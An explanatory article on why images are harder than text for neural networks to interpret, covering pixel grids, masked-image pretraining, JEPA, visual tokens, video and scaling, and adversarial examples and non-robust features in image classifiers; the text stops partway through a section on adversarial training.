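# Why machines find raw images harder to interpret than text, and how image classifiers use features that people do not

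## What a computer receives when it is given a picture or a sentence

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that tries to recover facts about the world from images, such as which objects a photograph shows and where they are. One of its core tasks is image classification, in which a program called a classifier assigns a picture one label, such as "dog" or "fire engine", from a fixed list. Natural language processing is the corresponding field for text. Both fields now use neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. Many researchers nonetheless think that raw images are harder for a machine to interpret than text, and that image classifiers often reach the right label using properties that people would not use. Both ideas start from how images and text differ as input to a program.

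A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue. A photograph 224 pixels on a side, a common size for classifiers, therefore contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) uses inputs of this size for the network that persuaded the field to adopt neural networks. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, none of the numbers means "dog". A green value of 87 at one spot could also occur in a picture of a lawn, and nothing in the grid marks where the dog stops and the sofa starts. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between such a grid and the word a person would use for it the "semantic gap".

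The sentence "The dog is on the sofa" reaches a language model as about six numbers. Each is the index of a token, a word or piece of a word, in a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Software decides exactly where to split the text, but the text is already made of units that people created, such as words. In *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), a collection of position statements by vision researchers, Zhuang Liu argues that words, phrases and sentences give language a ready hierarchy of units, and that vision has no agreed equivalent.

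The machine does not understand the tokens when they arrive. Each token is an index that points to a list of numbers (a vector). This vector typically starts out random, and the model has to learn anything about dogs from the contexts in which the token appears. Even after training, the input vector carries little meaning. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, looked up the nearest neighbours of words such as "car" and "ocean" at the input of one trained model, PaliGemma-3B. They found mostly variants of the same word, then meaningless fragments such as "pz", but no synonyms. The study is small and used only a handful of probe words, but its result fits how these models work, with meaning building up over the later layers. Text does supply a division into concepts at the start, because language already has separate words for dogs, sofas and being on top of something.

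### Small changes and large ones

Reducing the photograph's brightness by a tenth changes nearly all of its 150,528 numbers, except the very darkest, but the picture still shows a dog on a sofa. A pixel at (200, 150, 100), for example, becomes (180, 135, 90). If the camera shifts so that the scene moves one pixel to the left, every position in the grid takes the values its neighbour held before. The numbers change little across a blank wall but a lot along the edge of the dog. Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu, also writing in Kataoka and colleagues, note that pose, lighting and camera account for much of the variation in pixels while the objects stay the same.

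Now take "This mushroom is edible" and change the last word to "poisonous". One word is different and the advice has reversed.

How much the numbers change is a poor guide to how much the content changes, especially for images. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies: one with parts covered, one with a colour tint and one shifted by a single pixel. Measured pixel by pixel, all three are equally far from the original, although few people would notice the shift. A program that labelled each photograph by finding the stored photograph with the closest pixel values would often be wrong.

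Text has a version of this problem too, since two sentences that share almost no words can mean the same thing. But writing has already removed much of the irrelevant variation. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) points out that the letters CAT do not look like a cat. Readers treat font and size as incidental, whereas the texture, shading and background of a picture may all matter. A typed word gives the same token in any font, but if someone photographs the printed page, the machine again receives a grid of brightness values and must find the letters in it.

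### How a classifier learns

Li and colleagues work through a picture of just four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three possible labels. The classifier has one weight per pixel for each label. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and a constant of 1.1, the score for "cat" is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

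Other weights give scores of 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship", so the classifier labels the picture "dog". (The lecture slide shows 61.95 for "ship", which leaves out the constant.)

Suppose the picture is of a cat. Training needs a measure of how bad the answer was, called the loss. The usual choice turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Here the dog leads the cat by 534.7 points, the probability of "cat" is practically zero, and the loss is about 534.7. The gradient then gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. For this kind of classifier it has a simple form:

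gradient = (probability given to the label − 1 if the label is correct, or 0 if it is not) × input value.

The procedure moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.001, the cat's weight on the second pixel rises from −0.5 to −0.269, and the dog's falls from 1.3 to 1.069. One step over all the weights raises the cat's score by about 57 points and lowers the dog's by about 57. After many passes over a million labelled pictures, the weights settle on values that give the right label for most of them.

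Real networks have many layers, each of which computes new quantities from those of the layer before. Typically only the last layer does the weighing just described, and it weighs these quantities rather than raw pixels. A feature is any such quantity that a model can use to make its prediction. An algorithm called backpropagation carries the gradient back through the layers, so training adjusts the features as well as the weights on them.

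The formula contains the error and the value of the feature, but nothing about what a cat is or which parts of the picture a person would look at. Suppose 90 percent of the cow photographs in a collection show grass and only 10 percent of the others do. Finding grass then multiplies the odds of "cow" by nine, so a feature that responds to grass will lower the loss. People know that a cow on a beach is still a cow, but the classifier can't learn this unless its training pictures include some cows on beaches. Robert Geirhos gives the cow and its grass as a standard example of a shortcut. *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a vision scientist who worked on self-driving cars, makes the more general point that the system will come to associate the label "bus" with whatever the "bus" pictures have in common.

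Using grass to identify cows helps the network predict the training labels, because grass predicts cows in that collection. It will also predict them in test pictures from the same source. Training does not favour strange features as such. The outline of a cow also predicts the label, and how much the network relies on each feature depends on the data and on how easily the network can compute it.

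### The networks and the data

Most of the classic experiments use ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million web photographs that paid workers labelled by hand, using about 22,000 categories. The name "ImageNet" often refers only to the subset used in an annual contest, which has roughly 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and applies the same weights at every position. This helps because tying each weight to one position, as the four-pixel classifier does, makes the score depend on where things appear. Swapping the left and right columns of its picture, a crude stand-in for moving the camera, raises the cat's score from −96.8 to 67.5. The filters rely on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern useful in one part of the image is useful elsewhere, which Krizhevsky and colleagues call "strong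 and mostly correct". In the 2012 contest, their network's best entry failed to include the right label in its five guesses for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" describes an image classifier that had to be taught much of what stays the same in a picture when its pixel values change. The researchers trained it on shifted and mirrored crops of each picture, which multiplied the training set by 2,048. They also varied the colours at random, because an object is still the same object in different light. The colour changes alone reduced the error rate by more than a percentage point.

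Vision transformers borrow their design from language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cut a picture into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and fed the sequence to a transformer, as if the patches were words. A transformer is a network in which every item can draw on every other. A picture H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 picture cut into 16 by 16 patches becomes 196 items of 768 numbers each. At the start of training, the network has no information about which patches are neighbours. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but with 14 million to 300 million pictures it matched or beat them.

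Patches are only partly like words. A patch boundary can run through the middle of an ear, and exactly the same 768 numbers hardly ever occur twice except in flat areas, whereas "dog" recurs throughout a body of text. Liu calls patches "engineering conveniences rather than perceptual primitives".

Labels are expensive and contain little information. Choosing one category out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits per picture, or about 12 million bits for the whole contest set, while the network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained had 60 million weights to learn. Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. The network learns to predict one part of the data from another, for instance by filling in a hidden part of a picture, or to give matching vectors to two altered copies of the same picture.

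Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what such a network has learned. They freeze the network and train a simple weigh-and-add classifier on the vectors it produces. High accuracy means that the categories are easy to read off from the vectors. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the vectors may contain the information in a form that the simple classifier cannot use. For example, in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) got 73.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet from a linear probe of one self-supervised network, and 81.0 percent when they also retrained the network's last block of layers.

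A vision-language model takes a picture along with text and answers in text. Most have three parts, as Shanbhag and colleagues describe: a vision encoder that turns the picture into vectors, a small adapter that converts those into the format of word vectors, and a language model that processes the picture and text together. The vision encoder therefore does much of the interpreting before the language model receives the picture, and in PaliGemma-3B related image patches lie close together from the first layer. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, on different data, though *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes newer work that trains a single model on pictures and text from the beginning.

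### Three questions inside one claim

"Images are harder than text" runs together several things that could be true or false independently.

One question is whether images give a weaker learning signal than text, so that a network learns less from each example. Liu guesses that some kinds of visual ability may take 1,000 or even 10,000 times the effective computing and data that language does, though he says some of his points are speculative. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) measures a milder gap. It estimates how much training data makes the best use of a given computing budget, and finds that this amount grows faster for images than for text as models grow. The amount rises as the budget to the power 0.63 for images and 0.53 for text, so ten times the computing calls for about 4.3 times the image data and 3.4 times the text. These measurements don't explain the difference or show whether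 the features a network learns resemble a person's.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show whether classifiers rely on features that people do not use. Cows and grass usually appear together in these photographs, so a classifier that responds to grass will mostly give the same answers as one that responds to cows. Experimenters have to build pictures in which one cue appears without the other. They also have to distinguish between a network using a pattern that people cannot see at all and one using a pattern that people see perfectly well but give less weight.

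Systems that handle language well may still misread pictures, and a fluent, correct answer is weak evidence that they don't, because it may depend little on the picture. Shanbhag and colleagues tested PaliGemma-3B by switching off 20 of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, choosing those that drew most on the image. A second model rated 83 percent of the captions accurate before the change and 66 percent after it. For answers to questions about the pictures, the figure was 68 percent both times.

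## Predicting a missing word and predicting a missing piece of an image

To fill the blank in "She opened her umbrella because it had started to ___", a reader needs to know something about umbrellas and weather. Suppose someone cuts a small square out of a photograph of a dog on a sofa. If the square came from the middle of a cushion, a program with no notion of a sofa can fill the hole almost perfectly by continuing the colour and weave of the cloth around it.

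Kaiming He and colleagues built their masked autoencoder, a self-supervised network that learns by restoring hidden parts of pictures, around this contrast. BERT, a language model from 2018, had learned from text in a similar way, by restoring the roughly 15 percent of words that its training procedure hid. This worked very well for text, but attempts to do the same with images lagged behind. He and colleagues attributed this partly to convolutional networks, which had no convenient way to mark a gap in a picture, but vision transformers had already solved that problem.

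He and colleagues also point to differences in the data. People made language, so words are dense in meaning and hard to guess without understanding the sentence, whereas neighbouring patches of an image mostly repeat each other. The outputs differ too, because a model that restores text produces words, which already mean something, while a model that restores images produces only pixel values. In their closing discussion, they call images "merely recorded light", which is not divided into a visual equivalent of words.

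### How the masked autoencoder works

The program cuts a 224 by 224 picture into 196 patches and hides 147 of them (75 percent), chosen at random. The encoder, a vision transformer with 24 layers, processes only the 49 patches that remain. A much smaller decoder, with 8 layers, then receives the encoder's 49 vectors and 147 copies of a placeholder vector, each combined with the position of one missing patch. From these it outputs 768 numbers per patch, its guess at the red, green and blue values of 256 pixels. The loss is the average squared error over the hidden patches:

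loss = (1 / 112,896) × Σ (guessed value − true value)²,

where 112,896 is 147 × 768, the number of hidden values. After training, the researchers throw the decoder away and give the encoder whole pictures.

When BERT predicts a missing word, it can give "rain" a probability of 60 percent and "pour" 30 percent. A network trained with squared error to fill in a missing patch of an image must output one colour. If the patch could be either black fur or white wall, grey gives the lowest error on average, so the restored pictures tend to be blurry where the content is uncertain.

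### Hiding more of the picture

If the argument about redundancy is right, hiding 15 percent of an image should make a poor training exercise. A patch away from the border has eight neighbours. When 15 percent of the patches are hidden at random, about seven of those neighbours are visible on average, compared with two when 75 percent are hidden. With only two visible, the network has to work out what the picture shows before it can fill in much.

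He and colleagues trained networks with different shares of each image hidden and tested each network with a linear probe on ImageNet. Accuracy rose steadily from 54.6 percent to 73.5 percent as they hid more, and hiding 75 percent worked well. When they instead retrained the whole network on the labels (fine-tuning), hiding 40 to 80 percent worked about equally well, and every ratio beat the 82.5 percent accuracy of a network without this preparation. So hiding more of the image mainly affects how directly the categories can be read from the vectors.

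Another comparison in the same work tests the redundancy argument more cleanly, because it keeps the share of hidden patches at 75 percent. The researchers hid patches in a regular grid, leaving one visible in every block of four. Each hidden patch away from the border then has at least two visible neighbours, while with random hiding more than a third have one or none. The grid made the task easier and the restored pictures sharper, but linear probe accuracy fell to 66.0 percent. A harder task isn't always better, though, since hiding 75 percent in large blocks gave blurrier pictures and an even lower score, 63.9 percent.

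The decoder experiments concern the other half of the argument, that pixels are a low-level target. The linear probe reached 65.5 percent accuracy with a one-layer decoder and 73.5 percent with an eight-layer one. Some part of the network has to turn something like "the dog's ear goes here" back into colour values. If the decoder is too small, the last layers of the encoder do some of this work, and the probe reads the output of those layers. A trivial decoder is enough for BERT, because words are already at about the level of meaning that researchers want from the vectors.

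After fine-tuning, the one-layer and eight-layer versions scored 84.8 and 84.9 percent. The low-level target changed where in the network the useful features were, but did little to stop the network from learning them.

### Is 15 percent right for text?

The 15 percent masking rate for text was a convention, so its contrast with the 75 percent rate for images is weaker than it looks. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained BERT-style models at different masking rates and fine-tuned them on standard language tests. The best rate rose with model size, from about 15 percent for a model with 51 million weights to 20 percent for one with 124 million and 40 percent for one with 354 million. Even at 80 percent, where a sentence is nearly unreadable, the large model kept about 95 percent of its performance. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence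 follows from another, it scored 80.8 percent, compared with 84.2 percent at the 15 percent rate and 61.5 percent with no pretraining.

Text is also locally redundant. A reader can complete "___ Kong" without reading the rest of the sentence. Raising the masking rate from 15 to 40 percent makes training eight times as likely to hide such a phrase entirely. This is much the same remedy that He and colleagues used for images.

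Hiding more words removes context, but it also gives the model more words to predict, so it learns more from each sentence. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects by running the same text several times with different words hidden. When the model predicted 40 percent of the words but only 5 percent were missing at any one time, its MNLI score rose from 84.5 to 86.9 percent. So for text, losing context does harm, but in large models the extra predictions more than make up for it. For images, by contrast, the grid experiment suggests that removing nearby context is itself useful. He and colleagues did not separate the two effects when they varied the ratio, so both may have contributed to the 19-point rise in their linear probe.

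The masked autoencoder produces plausible pictures when 80 percent of the patches are hidden. When the same share of words was hidden from the text model, its average uncertainty about each missing word was about that of a choice among more than 1,000 equally likely words.

### Predicting vectors instead of pixels

If pixels are too low-level a target, a network can predict something more abstract instead. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network predicts the vectors that an encoder would compute for the hidden region. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes its three parts: a context encoder that processes the visible region, a target encoder that processes the hidden region, and a predictor that estimates the target encoder's vectors from the context encoder's.

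If both encoders output the same vector for every picture, the prediction is always perfect and the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, the image version, I-JEPA, moves the target encoder's weights slightly towards those of the context encoder after each step, instead of training them by gradient. The target encoder's weights are therefore a slowly changing average of the context encoder's weights over time.

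Researchers at Meta and several universities tested I-JEPA in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023). They typically chose four large target blocks, each covering 15 to 20 percent of the picture, and had the network predict them from the rest of a larger surrounding block, about a quarter of the picture on average. They then trained a linear probe on 1 percent of ImageNet's labels, or 12 to 13 pictures per category. The probe's accuracy was 66.9 percent when the network had learned to predict vectors, but 40.7 percent when it had learned to predict pixels, despite longer training. When the researchers turned the vector predictions back into pictures, the back of a bird or the top of a car had the right pose, but the fine detail and background varied from one sample to the next because the network had dropped much of what the context didn't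 determine.

This is strong evidence that the level of the target matters, with some qualifications. The 26-point gap again comes from linear probes. When each method was tested with whichever of fine-tuning or probing suited it best, a masked autoencoder reached 67.1 percent with the same 1 percent of labels, and an I-JEPA network of the same size reached 69.4 percent. What was hidden also mattered at least as much as the target. A smaller I-JEPA network scored 54.2 percent when large blocks were hidden and 17.6 percent when randomly scattered patches were hidden, although the masked autoencoder works best with scattered patches. Discarding detail also has a drawback. When linear probes were used to count objects in simple computer-drawn scenes, the masked autoencoder scored 90.5 percent and I-JEPA 86.7 percent.

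### Do learned visual tokens behave like words?

Another remedy is to give images a vocabulary. A visual tokenizer is a network that replaces each region of a picture with one code from a fixed list, chosen so that a second network can rebuild the picture from the codes. He and colleagues trained a model to predict the codes of missing regions instead of their pixels. Predicting codes worked no better than predicting pixel values adjusted for each patch's brightness and contrast. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 85.3 percent with codes and 85.4 percent with adjusted pixels. With a linear probe, it was 71.6 percent with codes and 73.9 percent with adjusted pixels.

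In *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens*, Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024) studied how closely the codes resemble words. They used five tokenizers, with lists of 1,024 to 16,384 codes, to encode collections of photographs, and compared the results with captions of those photographs in up to 36 languages.

In any language, a few words such as "the" appear very often and most words are rare. The visual codes are used far more evenly, and almost all of them appear within the first 100 pictures. As a result, Huffman coding, a compression method that gives shorter encodings to more common items, shrank the captions by 34.9 percent and the visual codes by only 2.9 percent.

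This result is consistent with the claim that images are full of redundancy, because the tokenizer has already compressed each region heavily and Huffman coding does not take into account which codes are next to each other. The result does show that no small set of codes keeps recurring from picture to picture, as common words do in a language.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that the codes mostly stand for parts of objects, but the evidence for this is weak. Guessing the most likely object part from a code is right 4 to 7 percent of the time, depending on the tokenizer, compared with 2 to 4 percent for whole objects. But in the same comparison, a code removes a smaller share of the uncertainty about the label for parts than for whole objects. It is safer to say that no code corresponds reliably to any nameable thing.

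They also trained a program to find grammatical rules in the sequences. For English captions, the program's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely words at each step. For the visual codes of photographs from the same collection, they were about as uncertain as a choice among 672 equally likely codes. Part of this gap arises because the program processed each picture row by row, which puts a patch and the one directly below it several places apart. A grammar for two-dimensional arrangements might do better.

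Written text may be the wrong thing to compare with pixels. A photograph is a recording, so its closer counterpart in language is recorded speech, a stream of air-pressure measurements with no gaps between most of the words. Someone has to transcribe it before it becomes text. Chan and colleagues mention earlier work on HuBERT, a self-supervised network for audio, whose learned units line up fairly well with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. A network can therefore recover word-like pieces from a raw signal. But speech contains such pieces because speakers put them there, and nobody built the view from a window out of a few dozen standard elements. Comparing images with speech is fairer than comparing them with text, but much of the difference remains.

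### Text as a record of human thought

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Physical Intelligence, offers another explanation for the difference in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). Researchers had hoped that predicting video would teach a model about the physical world much as experience teaches people, but the results have fallen short of what predicting text achieved. Levine suggests that language models took a shortcut. Text records the results of human thinking, so a model that learns to predict text may copy some of the mental representations behind it without having to discover how people formed them from what they saw and did. He describes this as a very indirect way of scanning human brains. Video contains no comparable record, so a model that learns from it has to form such representations itself.

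He gave a more concrete example in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: trying to predict everything that will happen in view of a camera pointed out of a window. One could study how pedestrians behave in crowds, or the ice particles in the clouds, and spend decades on the clouds without getting to the people. A written account of the same scene includes only what its writer cared about.

Levine's account goes further than the argument about redundancy. If redundancy between neighbouring patches were the only problem, hiding more of them would solve it. On Levine's account, no hiding scheme could be a complete solution, because what is missing is someone's judgement of what matters. JEPA's choice to predict vectors can be seen as a partial substitute for that judgement, since the network drops whatever it cannot predict. But some things that are hard to predict are also important, such as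 where a pedestrian will step next.

Levine's account is hard to test, since nobody has a large body of text that does not come from people thinking. It also concerns general reasoning more than recognition, and a network could learn excellent features for telling dogs from sofas without acquiring anyone's thoughts. Levine is hopeful about robots because a robot has a job to do, which determines what it should look for. He compares this with watching a year of sport on television, where someone who knows from the start that they will have to play tennis will learn much more than someone who does not.

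### What video adds

A still photograph doesn't show which patches will move together. In a video, the dog gets up and the sofa stays where it is, which gives a network some evidence of where one object ends and the next begins. In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that video also holds physical information that is difficult to put into words. Tying a knot, for example, is hard to explain in writing.

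The video version of JEPA supports part of this. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, a set of networks that learned only by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of videos. They did particularly well on tasks that depend on fine differences in motion, where large networks trained on still images from the internet fell short. Later versions try to recover some of the detail that predicting vectors tends to lose. According to *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2 trained larger networks on selected video, and V-JEPA 2.1 added training on predictions for each location, to improve local features while preserving the ability to recognize whole scenes.

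Vincent Sitzmann of MIT says in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* that a transformer that generates video frame by frame, by simply predicting the next pixels, soon produces images that look like noise. Text models largely avoid this problem, probably partly because text has distinct units and images don't. A language model's next word is always a real word, even if it's a poor choice, whereas a predicted frame can be slightly wrong in every pixel, and the next prediction starts from those errors. Sitzmann's group addressed this with Diffusion Forcing, a method that combines step-by-step generation with diffusion, which produces images by removing noise in stages.

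In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, a researcher who used to favour predicting vectors argues for predicting pixels over 10 or 20 seconds. He says the task is unambiguous, as next-word prediction is, and that such a clear signal can produce good features. He grants that predicting every pixel minutes or hours ahead seems both very hard and unnecessary.

Recent results suggest that pretraining on video helps a model with spatial puzzles more than pretraining on text does. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* compares a video diffusion model with a language model on puzzles about coloured grids, visual games, route planning and cellular automata, which are grids that change step by step under fixed rules. Both models had small trainable add-ons. The video model received the tasks as images, the language model received them as text, and the video model learned from fewer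 examples. This shows that the advantage of text depends on the task, but it is only weak evidence about general reasoning, because text is an awkward format for spatial tasks.

### Training on both from scratch

When a vision-language model is built from an already trained language model, it is hard to tell what the pictures contributed. *Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper from Meta and New York University, avoided this problem by training a combined model from scratch to predict the next word in text and to recover images and video frames from noise.

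Patel had told Levine about a Google DeepMind researcher's view that video does little for a model's text abilities because images enter the model as compressed pixels, at a lower level of meaning than words. The Meta and New York University experiments partly support that view. Adding 520 billion tokens of video to 520 billion tokens of text made the model very slightly better at predicting ordinary web text and slightly worse at predicting a different collection of text. Adding captioned pictures did more harm than adding video, apparently because captions are an unusual kind of writing.

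Training on text did improve the images that the model generated. The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video* reports that training on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures plus 80 billion tokens of video worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Replacing the video with plain text or captioned pictures also helped, so the gain was not specific to video.

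The researchers' estimates of how much data each kind of input needs also imply a widening gap. As the computing budget grows, the best number of weights rises as the budget to the power 0.37 for images and 0.47 for text. Combined with the data exponents of 0.63 and 0.53, this gives the best amount of data for a model with N weights:

images: N^(0.63/0.37) ≈ N^1.70

text: N^(0.53/0.47) ≈ N^1.13

The ratio between them grows as about N^0.57. A model with 100 billion weights would need 14 times as much image data relative to text as a model with 1 billion, and a model with a trillion weights would need 51 times as much. These figures extrapolate far beyond the study's standard model, which has 2.3 billion weights.

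The gap also depends on the network's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. With this design, the data exponents were 0.64 for images and 0.59 for text, and the same calculation gives factors of about 5 and 10 instead of 14 and 51. The gap narrowed almost entirely because text needed more data with this design.

The text exponent comes from predicting words and the image exponent from generating pictures, which requires rendering details such as fur and cloth accurately as well as knowing what the picture contains. These figures therefore don't show that recognising objects takes that much more data than understanding sentences.

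The visual side also had a head start, because the scaling experiments passed every image through SigLIP 2, an existing encoder that had learned from captioned pictures and whose weights stayed fixed. In a separate test, the team gave the model raw pixel values in 14-by-14 patches. It generated clearly worse images, but came fairly close to the models with ready-made encoders at answering questions about pictures.

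## Training on images whose labels look wrong to people

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on features that people do not use by making an adversarial perturbation. This is a small change to an image, chosen to alter the model's answer without changing what people see in the image.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by keeping fixed the weights that training normally adjusts and adjusting the pixels instead. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choice. They tried this on the type of network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and it labelled all of their randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

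Random noise is far less effective than tailored changes at causing a classifier to make mistakes. When noise made pictures of handwritten digits hardly readable, a classifier still identified about half of them correctly, but tailored changes about a sixteenth as strong caused it to misclassify all of them.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation based on the weigh-and-add classifier. Suppose it has n input values and weights of average size m. Someone raises each value by a small amount ε where its weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. Every one of these changes pushes the score up, and together they give

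change in score = ε × m × n.

Each value has changed by at most ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of values, and a typical photograph has 150,528.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over short distances. To test this, they computed how the loss would change with each pixel value, then moved every value by ε in the direction that increased the loss. Changing each value once, by about one brightness step, made a well-known network label a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

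This explains how a faint pattern spread over the whole picture can have a large effect, but not why a classifier would give weight to faint patterns. One possible reason is that they predict the label.

A made-up task shows how that could work. Each picture has 10,000 pixels and belongs to one of two categories, labelled +1 and −1. Each pixel's value is 0.02 times the label, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 50.8 percent of the time, which is barely better than chance. Averaging all the pixels keeps the 0.02 times the label but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Because 0.02 is twice that, the sign of the average matches the label 97.7 percent of the time.

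If every pixel is shifted by 0.04 towards the wrong label, the average leans 0.02 the wrong way and gives the right label only 2.3 percent of the time. A person would hardly notice the shift, because it is a twenty-fifth of the noise already in each pixel. If each pixel were instead shifted up or down by 0.04 at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the average would typically move by only 0.0004.

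Suppose the pictures also contain one large shape, whose brightness is 2 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of that brightness matches the label 97.7 percent of the time, so on ordinary pictures the shape predicts the label as well as the average of the pixels does. After a shift of 0.04, the sign still matches 97.5 percent of the time.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

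Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined this contrast formally in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature f as any function that takes a picture x and returns a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and the average of its square is 1. The label y is +1 or −1.

A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

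It is robustly useful if this still holds after an opponent has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

average of [the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to 0. In the made-up task, the pixel average and the large shape both have a usefulness of 0.89. Under the worst shift of 0.04, the shape's value falls to 0.88, while the average's falls to −0.89 and the average points to the wrong label.

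Ilyas and colleagues expected classifiers to use both features that are easy to reverse and features that are hard to reverse, because the loss in ordinary training does not measure this difference. They wrote that the presence of a tail or ears is "no more natural to a classifier ...".

The definitions are loose. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that every dataset has non-robust features under them, because for any robust feature you can define a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the real images. The case for non-robust features therefore depends on experiments showing that networks learn them.

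### The relabelled pictures

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels on a side in ten categories. Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from it as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target category.
3. They adjusted the pixels in 100 small steps until the classifier gave the target label, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Spread evenly over the picture, the limit comes to about 2.3 brightness steps per value.
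4. They gave the picture the target category as its new label.

The training set had two versions. In the random-target version, each image's target category was random. In the fixed-target version, it was always the next category on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog", and a person would find every label wrong.

The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on these sets and tested them on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine kinds of animal.

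| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more striking than this comparison suggests, because a network that learned what people see in the pictures would do worse than guessing. Having learned that things with wings and beaks are "cats", it would label the test birds "cat" and get nearly everything wrong. The actual network gave the correct label 43.7 percent of the time and the shifted label 16.2 percent of the time. It had learned to recognise cats from pictures of birds. (The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because the groups are very uneven. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in them.)

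The new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats and help to identify them. If the perturbations had only exploited accidents in the first classifier's weights, a network trained on them would have learned nothing useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

A control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-target set with a classifier trained to resist perturbations, the new network gave the correct label 5.8 percent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 percent of the time, so it had learned from what was visible. The main result also held on a separately collected test set, where the networks scored 55 percent with random targets and 44 percent with fixed ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10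 and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent respectively.

The random-target figure overstates how much the network learned from non-robust features. With random targets, the visible content of a picture has no relation to its label, so even a slight push towards the visible look of a cat gives a network something to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5 percent accuracy on the random-target set, and a more powerful classifier might have done better. On the fixed-target set it reached 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, because there the visible bird counts against "cat" and a slight push cannot outweigh it. The fixed-target figure of 43.7 percent is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, although it is lower.

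Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered pictures with entirely wrong labels, and it also did well on the ordinary test pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, suggest how this can happen. A classifier that has linked green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on that label can learn to link green with frogs. People can easily see green, so learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence that a network uses features people do not notice. The results of Ilyas and colleagues are evidence of this only because the changes to their pictures were tightly limited in size.

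### Training networks to resist perturbations

If non-robust features cause the trouble, a network that learns without them should be harder to fool. Adversarial training tries to bring this about. In the version that Ilyas and colleagues used, the procedure first spends seven steps making each training picture as misleading as it can within the limit, and then adjusts the weights to give the right label anyway. Formally, it looks for the weights that minimise

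average of [the highest loss on x + δ over all allowed δ].

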